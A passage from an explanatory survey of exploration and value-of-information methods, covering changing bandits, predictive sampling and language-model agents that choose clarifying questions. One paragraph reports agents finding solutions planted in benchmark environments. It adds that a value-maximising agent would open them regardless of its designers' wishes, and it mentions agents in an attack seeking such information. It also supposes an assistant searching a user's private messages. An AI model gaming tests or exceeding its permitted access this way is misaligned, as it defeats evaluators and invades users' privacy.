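The agents moved through computer-generated mazes. Some rooms were easy to fall into, some had exits to many places, and in others an action sometimes moved the agent at random. Gruaz and colleagues measured how many states each agent had not found after a set number of steps, how accurate its model was, and how evenly it had spread its visits.

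Information gain was almost always best on the first two measures, and novelty was best on the third. An agent that sought both came close to the best result on all three measures in every type of maze. The ranking of the other rewards depended heavily on the maze.

None of the three measures is the return on a later task. Model accuracy, for instance, counts an error in a useless corner as much as an error on the only route to a goal. The study therefore supports information gain as a way to learn an environment, which the planning phase needs, but it doesn't show how much reward the better model would bring.

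Gruaz and colleagues favor even visits for a different reason. They argue that the world changes, so an agent has to keep checking all of it for new sources of reward. Information gain fades once the agent's model is accurate, so it gives the agent little reason to return to a room it knows, whereas an agent that seeks novelty keeps going back to places it has neglected.

### When the environment changes

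A record of the environment stays useful when the reward changes, but not when the environment changes. If someone rearranges the house, the robot's map of it is wrong for every task.

A variation on a coin game from Liu, Kuang and Van Roy (2022), in *Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling*, shows what happens to old information. In each round, an agent chooses between a familiar option that pays 0.6 on average and a coin that pays 1 for heads and nothing for tails. Each coin always lands the same way, but in each round there is a probability q that a new coin replaces the current one. New coins come from a bag with equal numbers of all-heads and all-tails coins. The agent sees how a coin lands only by tossing it.

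If the agent saw tails k rounds ago, the probability that the coin would now land heads is (1 − (1 − q)^k) / 2. With q = 0.01, this is 5% after ten rounds and 32% after a hundred. The old result becomes less informative over time, and the probability eventually returns to near one half.

If an agent believes the coin never changes, it tosses it once, sees tails and goes back to the familiar option for good. It earns 0.6 per round and never finds out when a better coin has arrived. An agent that knows the coin gets replaced waits and then tries again. If the coin lands heads, it keeps tossing until it sees tails. The table gives the waiting time that earns the most in the long run.

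| Chance of a new coin in each round | Rounds to wait after tails | Average reward per round |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 77 | 0.79 |
| 1% | 24 | 0.78 |
| 10% | 7 | 0.72 |
| 50% | 3 | 0.63 |
| Above 67% | never worth testing | 0.60 |

An agent that could always see the coin for free would earn 0.80. When the coin changes slowly, an agent can earn nearly as much by testing it occasionally, and this exploration stays worthwhile indefinitely. If the coin changes faster, the agent needs to test more often, and each test is worth less. Once results go out of date quickly enough, the agent should ignore the coin.

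### Discounting information that will soon expire

Thompson sampling does not account for information expiring. In the original game of Liu and colleagues, the familiar option pays 0.99 and the chance of a new coin is 99%, so the agent should always take the familiar option. Thompson sampling instead samples a possible state of the coin and tosses the coin if that state is "heads", which happens nearly half the time or more. It earns at most 0.75 per round. With a very large number of changing coins, only 1% of them all-heads, it earns at most 0.02, because the states it samples almost always include a coin that is currently good.

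Many existing methods for changing bandits give recent observations more weight or start afresh from time to time. Liu and colleagues point out that this improves the agent's estimates but doesn't alter how it explores. Their own rule, predictive sampling, has three steps in each round:

1. The agent draws a plausible sequence of all future rewards, for every arm, from its posterior.
2. It pretends that this sequence is the true future, and works out what each arm should be expected to pay now.
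3. It pulls the arm with the highest result.

Reasoning backwards from the future measures how much the present and the future have in common. If a new coin is almost certain to arrive before the next round, knowing the future reveals almost nothing about the present coin. The estimate for that coin stays between 0.49 and 0.51, so the agent never chooses it over an option that yields 0.99. If nothing changes, the future reveals each arm's true average, and the rule is the same as Thompson sampling.

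The rule also does reasonably well in the slower game with a familiar option of 0.6. When the chance of a new coin is 1%, half of the agent's retests come within 16 rounds of seeing tails, whereas the best fixed plan retests in the 25th. But the rule is only an approximation, and it keeps testing until the chance of a new coin reaches about 80%, although tests lose reward on average once that chance is above 67%.

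Liu and colleagues measure how much useful information an environment produces by its predictive information, which is what the latest rewards reveal about future rewards that earlier rewards did not. In an unchanging bandit, the total equals the entropy of the reward distribution. In most changing bandits, it grows in proportion to time, so there is no fixed limit on the information available to the agent. In the coin game, predictive information is 0.035 bits per round when the chance of a new coin is 1%, 0.17 bits at 10% and only 0.00007 bits at 99%. Liu and colleagues also prove that in some changing bandits, every agent's regret relative to an adviser who can see all future rewards grows in proportion to the number of rounds.

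In their simulations, the average rewards of two arms drifted at different speeds, and a parameter, γ, set how much of an arm's average carried over to the next round. Predictive sampling earned more than Thompson sampling over 1,000 rounds in all 15 combinations they tried. It explores more selectively because its draws vary less, relative to Thompson sampling's, when less of an arm's average carries over. If the agent hasn't tried an arm for a long time and the noise is as large as the spread of the averages, predictive sampling's formula gives its draws 56% of the variance of Thompson sampling's when γ is 0.9, and 0.5% when γ is 0.1.

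These agents knew in advance how fast each arm drifted. Liu and colleagues argue that a designer can often estimate this from past data. Without such data, an agent that wrongly believes an arm is stable can still miss a change, because the rule relies on the agent's own model to predict how long information will last.

### When the insurance is worth its price

Based on the leading terms in the earlier table, exploring once for every possible task takes less exploration than starting afresh for each task when there are more tasks than states. If the designer can estimate the number of tasks, exploring once for all of them should take less exploration even with far fewer tasks. For one known task, it has no advantage over ordinary exploration.

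Checking in advance is worth less if the agent can learn while it works. In the building with ten rooms, an agent that made no advance checks would pick the wrong door at most once per room if it remembered the result. So checking a room's doors beforehand is worth at most 0.5, even with a request every day for years.

Change further reduces the value of a check. Suppose that each day there is a chance r that someone decides again at random which of a room's doors will open. The check is then worth 0.05 / (0.1 + 0.9r), because the agent may not get a request for that room before the information goes out of date. If a check reduces reward by 0.3, it is worthwhile only when r is below about 7%. Advance exploration is therefore most attractive when the environment is stable and mistakes during practice matter much less than mistakes on the job, as they do for a robot that trains in an accurate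 simulator.

Practice can cause harm. The method of Jin and colleagues assumes that every episode starts afresh, and it first trains the agent to reach every state it can, with no reward to mark any of them as bad. In a house with an open stairwell, the robot would practise reaching the bottom by any route, including falling, until it could do so reliably.

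## Language-model agents deciding whether to ask, look or act

A language model is a neural network trained on large amounts of text to predict what comes next. A language-model agent uses the model's output to choose actions, such as asking the user a question, running a search or submitting finished work. Requests to such agents usually leave something out, so the agent has to decide whether to find out more or go ahead. Repeated questions interrupt the user, so the agent can't explore as freely as a robot practising in a simulator, which can learn things it will never use.

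The idea of choosing questions by their value predates these agents. *Conversation as Action Under Uncertainty* (2013) applies it to earlier dialogue systems. Language models make the probabilities easy to obtain, because a designer can prompt the model for them.

### Pricing a question

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, give a procedure that requires no further training. At each turn:

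1. The model gives a probability to each hypothesis on a list of things the user might want.
2. For each question it could ask, it predicts how likely each answer would be under each hypothesis.
3. For each possible answer, it rereads the conversation with that answer added and gives new probabilities.
4. The program calculates the expected utility of the best action now and after each answer. The average improvement is the value of the question.
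5. The program subtracts the price of asking. If any question is still worth more than zero, the agent asks the best one. Otherwise it acts.

This is the knowledge gradient applied to conversation, because it looks only one question ahead.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a hotel in Cambridge. In this invented example, the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 to Cambridge in England and 0.1 to Cambridge in Massachusetts, and has no idea whether the user wants breakfast. A hotel in the right city is worth 100 points, and getting the breakfast right adds 4. A hotel in the wrong city is worth nothing. Each question subtracts 3 points for the user's time and annoyance.

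| What the assistant asks | Information gained | Expected value of the booking | Value minus the price of asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 bits | 91.8 | 91.8 |
| Whether the user wants breakfast | 1 bit | 93.6 | 90.6 |
| Which city | 0.47 bits | 102 | 99 |
| Both | 1.47 bits | 104 | 98 |

The assistant asks about the city. The breakfast question is then worth 2, less than the penalty for asking it, so the assistant makes the booking. An assistant that always picked the most informative question would start with breakfast. If it could ask only one question, it would do worse than if it asked none.

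The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. If the booking is non-refundable, learning the city a minute after making it is worth nothing. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) points out that existing decision-theoretic methods all predict this effect but that none of them measured it.

### Experiments with the value rule

Dong and colleagues tested their procedure with GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight recommendations and online shopping. They compared it with alternatives that included asking a fixed number of questions and asking until the model's stated confidence passed a threshold. Even after tuning, these alternatives beat the procedure in only 2 of 20 conditions. The table gives Gemini's total reward on a mixture of animal guessing, where a correct answer earned 1, and diagnosis, where a correct answer earned 10.

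| Price of a question | Value-of-information agent | Best tuned alternative |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 8.64 | 8.30 |
| 0.02 | 7.72 | 6.88 |
| 0.05 | 5.01 | 3.65 |
| 0.10 | 1.38 | 2.28 |
| 0.20 | −0.96 | 0 (never asking) |

An agent that follows this rule and has accurate beliefs can't do worse on average than one that acts at once, because it asks only when it expects to gain. Unless the loss in the last row was due to chance, it therefore suggests the model overestimated how much its questions would help.

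In these experiments the agent chose from a fixed set of questions. Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, have the model write its own. Their agent, REVOIR, keeps five hypotheses about what the user means, proposes five questions, simulates the user's answers and scores the reply it would then give. They also built REIGN, a version that values a question by how much information it would gain about the user's intent. The two agents are otherwise alike, which makes this an unusually direct comparison of the two rules.

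One test used ambiguous factual questions, with one language model playing the user and another grading the final answer from 0 to 1. The results are for Llama-3.1-8B, a small model. The word limits set how long a message can be before the agent has to count it as a penalty.

| Method | Questions per conversation | Correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 0 | 0.495 |
| REVOIR, tightest word limits | 1.9 | 0.537 |
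| REIGN, tightest word limits | 2.0 | 0.526 |
| REVOIR, loosest word limits | 5.6 | 0.553 |
| REIGN, loosest word limits | 9.1 | 0.536 |
| Vote among 20 sampled replies | 5.6 | 0.564 |

The two rules differ little in correctness. They differ more in the number of questions, because REIGN keeps asking after the answers have stopped improving its reply. The highest-scoring method doesn't calculate the value of information. It samples 20 replies, takes a vote on whether to ask or answer, and picks the best reply on the winning side. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues report that this kind of voting beat REVOIR at medium to high word limits only by using up to two to four times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

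REVOIR can also take into account that the user may correct a mistake. In the hotel example, suppose the booking is refundable and having to correct the city lowers its value to the user by 5. Booking in England straight away is then worth 102 − 0.1 × 5 = 101.5, more than the 99 from asking first. When Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allowed corrections in the experiment with the small model, only REVOIR reduced its total of questions and corrections. At its best, REIGN was slightly more accurate than REVOIR, at 0.58 against 0.57, but it needed 6.9 questions and corrections per conversation, compared with 3.6 for REVOIR.

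In a second test, agents had to prepare meals for simulated users with hidden preferences, such as non-dairy milk. REVOIR had example users but no additional training, and satisfied 56% to 59% of preferences. A model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about six points better than an agent that always asked. The penalty for each question was only 0.0005, so REVOIR must have stopped mainly because it estimated almost no benefit from asking more.

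The value rule also applies when there is no user to ask. A model working on a mathematics problem may try an approach, see it fail and switch to another. *Beyond Markovian* (2025) introduces BARL, a method that uses the Bayes-adaptive construction to train models to do this. Under this construction, an approach can be worth trying because its failure would redirect the search. BARL outperformed standard reinforcement learning on synthetic and mathematical problems and used tokens more efficiently.

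### Seeking information about the answer

Much of the work on question-asking uses information gain instead of value of information, but studies differ in what the information is about. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025) measures information gain over the solutions the model might produce. A detail that leaves the solution unchanged therefore has no value, which brings this way of choosing questions closer to one based on action. But it still gives a trivial difference between two solutions the same weight as a disastrous one.

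Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, combine the two rules in a version of Battleship. A player who can't see the ships either asks a partner a yes-or-no question or fires at a square. Their program uses information gain to pick the question that reveals most about the whole board. It asks that question only if the chance of a hit on the next shot, discounted for the delay, would be higher than the chance of a hit now.

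Without help, 18.5% of Llama-4-Scout's questions and 14.6% of GPT-4o's had no information gain. With the full set of improvements, which also covered where to fire, Llama-4-Scout's win rate rose from 8% to 82% against human players and from 0% to 67% against GPT-5, then a leading model. Information gain probably works well here because nearly everything a player can learn about the board helps them find ships.

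Other researchers train models to gather information, but the evidence is mixed on whether the skill carries over to new tasks. *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe* (2026) trains a model to imitate a Bayesian program that maximises information gain, and finds no comparable transfer to a task left out of training. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) uses a reward for information gain, and reports transfer to unseen domains and to a different information-gathering task. It also notes that maximising information gain only one step ahead can fail, as in the caterpillar's walk to the bush.

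### Whether models ask about what matters

A model without an explicit rule might still have learned to ask useful questions. Tang, Fan and colleagues tested this in *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) with 43 planning tasks, such as routing vehicles and scheduling staff. A simulated operator knows facts that are missing from the records, and the agent can learn them only by asking about specific objects.

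An optimisation program calculates how much each fact matters. For every possible plan, it takes the larger of two losses, one if the fact holds and one if it doesn't. The value of the fact is the smallest such loss across all plans, which is zero if a single plan is best either way. Unlike expected value, this calculation doesn't require a probability for each fact.

In a task about blending sweets, for example, a change in the price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but leaves the best recipe the same, so an agent choosing a recipe gains nothing by asking about that price. A change in the price of maltose does change the best recipe, so it is worth asking about.

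Tang and colleagues paired many of the useful facts with "twins" that sound just as important but don't affect the plan. Three of the four models tested asked questions regularly. Before submitting a plan, these three learned 39% to 52% of the useful facts and 32% to 41% of the twins, so they only weakly favored the useful facts. On 17 larger tasks, this preference disappeared. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, asked about 11 questions on each of these tasks but learned only 37% of the useful facts.

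The fourth model, GLM-5.3 Flash, asked 0.6 questions per task. Almost all of its first plans were impossible to carry out. On a scale where an impossible plan loses 1, GPT-6.1 Sol lost an average of 0.60 with its first plan, compared with 0.03 when it received all the facts at the start. It could evidently solve most of the problems but didn't gather the facts it needed. The results are preliminary, with one run per model on each task.

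### Stopping too early and asking too much

In most of these experiments, models left to their own judgement act too soon, while agents that follow an uncertainty rule, such as REIGN, ask too much. In the experiments on ambiguous questions, larger models without an explicit rule acted too soon. GPT-5.4-mini asked very few questions once its reasoning setting was above "low", perhaps because it used the extra reasoning to refine its answer.

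Bandit experiments give similar results. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) finds that models given only a general instruction to do well often settle early on a worse arm. Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026), in *Semantic Bandits*, show that the names of the arms also matter. Informative names made models explore less, which helped when the names matched the rewards but severely hurt performance when they didn't. This is another case of the wrong-prior problem, and here the designer may not know the model has the prior. Models also explored more with negative rewards than with equivalent positive ones.

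Models seem to be better at proposing options than at deciding when to stop. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (2025) finds that they are relatively good at suggesting a few candidates from a very large set of actions. This fits the design of REVOIR, where the model supplies hypotheses and questions and an explicit calculation compares their values.

Agents also ignore useful information they have already seen. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) planted complete solutions in the environments of three sets of computer tasks. On Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, agents came across the solution in 79% to 81% of runs but opened or used it in only 37% to 50%. In 97.5% of attempts at AppWorld, a set of everyday digital tasks, gpt-oss-120b saw a description of a command that returns the full solution, but it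 used the command in only 0.5% of attempts.

More reasoning helped here. On Terminal-Bench, gpt-oss-120b used the solution in 11% of runs at its lowest reasoning setting and 37% at its highest. Giving agents a dedicated editing tool made them less likely to look, apparently because they went straight to editing.

Some agents may not have opened the solutions because their training discourages cheating, so the low rates don't only measure failure to recognise useful information. An agent that calculated the value of information correctly would open the file whether or not its designers wanted it to. The agents in the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face seem to have looked for similar information.

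### What satiation rests on

An agent that follows the value rule uses its own estimates to decide when to stop, so it stops at the right point only if those estimates are good. In the hotel example, the assistant asks about the city only if it gives Massachusetts a probability above 2.9%. If it states 2% when the right figure is 10%, it never asks, and loses 7.2 per request on average. Overestimating the probability does less harm here. If it states 10% when the right figure is 1%, it asks and loses about 2 per request on average, which is the 3 deducted for asking minus the roughly 1 that the question is worth.

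Dong and colleagues checked how often a model's favourite hypothesis was right at each level of stated confidence. The models were reasonably well calibrated when guessing animals but less so in medical diagnosis, where a correct answer was worth ten times as much. Training can help. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) uses one model trained to give calibrated beliefs and another to simulate results when choosing biology experiments. The combination extracted about 2.5 times as much information as the best model that relied on prompting alone. That figure measures information about the hypothesis, so it doesn't show how much better any later decision would be.

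The designer or user also has to decide how much to penalize the agent for asking questions. Dong and colleagues call their method parameter-free, but the designer still sets the penalty for a question and the reward for a correct answer. In REVOIR's question-answering test, the user sets limits on how many words to read and write per message. Messages within the limits carry no penalty, so a user can't use the limits to discourage frequent short questions.

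The benefit of a tool call is harder to measure. *ToolGate* (2026) notes that a single run can't establish a call's exact value because it doesn't show what would have happened without the call. Its experiments partly address this by having the model answer just before and just after each call.

The penalty for gathering information may also leave out some harms, as in the example of the bribed official. If the hotel assistant could settle the city question at a smaller penalty by searching the user's private messages, the rule would select that search unless the designer had included the loss of privacy in the penalty or forbidden the search. Dong and colleagues recommend limits on the data an agent collects, but these limits are separate from the value calculation.

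### The argument for investigation as a drive

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that current agents lack curiosity altogether. While an agent works, the weights of its language model stay fixed. Sampling more varied replies, or searching among them, changes what designers draw from the model without improving its predictions about the world. They would call an agent curious only if it:

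- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions
- improves those predictions from what it observes
- chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them
- keeps what it has learned after the observations have left the limited text the model can read at once.

An agent with open-ended curiosity would also decide for itself what to investigate.

The paper is a position paper with no new experiments. It compares published systems with these requirements and describes a few that nearly meet them. One of them, WorldLLM, keeps hypotheses about its environment in ordinary language and chooses actions without any task reward. Prediction error worked best of the signals its designers tried, although an agent rewarded for prediction error can get stuck watching a noisy television. None of these examples shows that a drive to investigate yields more task reward than a good estimate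 of the value of information.

Amayuelas and colleagues also cite the planted solutions as evidence that agents discover information without acting on it. Those solutions were extremely useful for the task, so agents that ignored them failed to recognise their value for the task. An agent could overcome this failure without valuing information for its own sake.

The third requirement conflicts most clearly with the value rule, because it excludes agents whose actions depend entirely on task reward. Amayuelas and colleagues propose testing for this by offering an agent several actions with similar task value. A curious agent should prefer the most informative one, and the preference should disappear when the designer removes the agent's internal reward for learning. The Bayes-optimal caterpillar would fail this test because it had no internal reward to remove.

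They anticipate the objection that a model's predictions already improve as it reads more observations. They accept this, but reply that the improvement doesn't determine what the agent investigates next and is lost when the text is no longer available. The first point is true of many agents, but not of REVOIR, which chooses questions by simulating how the answers would change its beliefs and its response.

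Amayuelas and colleagues have a stronger case when nobody has specified a task, for instance when an agent has to find a research problem worth solving. The value of information is undefined until someone specifies what counts as a good outcome, or at least which tasks might follow. An internal reward for learning would give an agent without a task something to pursue. But most agents also have a user's request to fulfil, and Amayuelas and colleagues acknowledge that how to weigh that request against the internal reward is an open problem.
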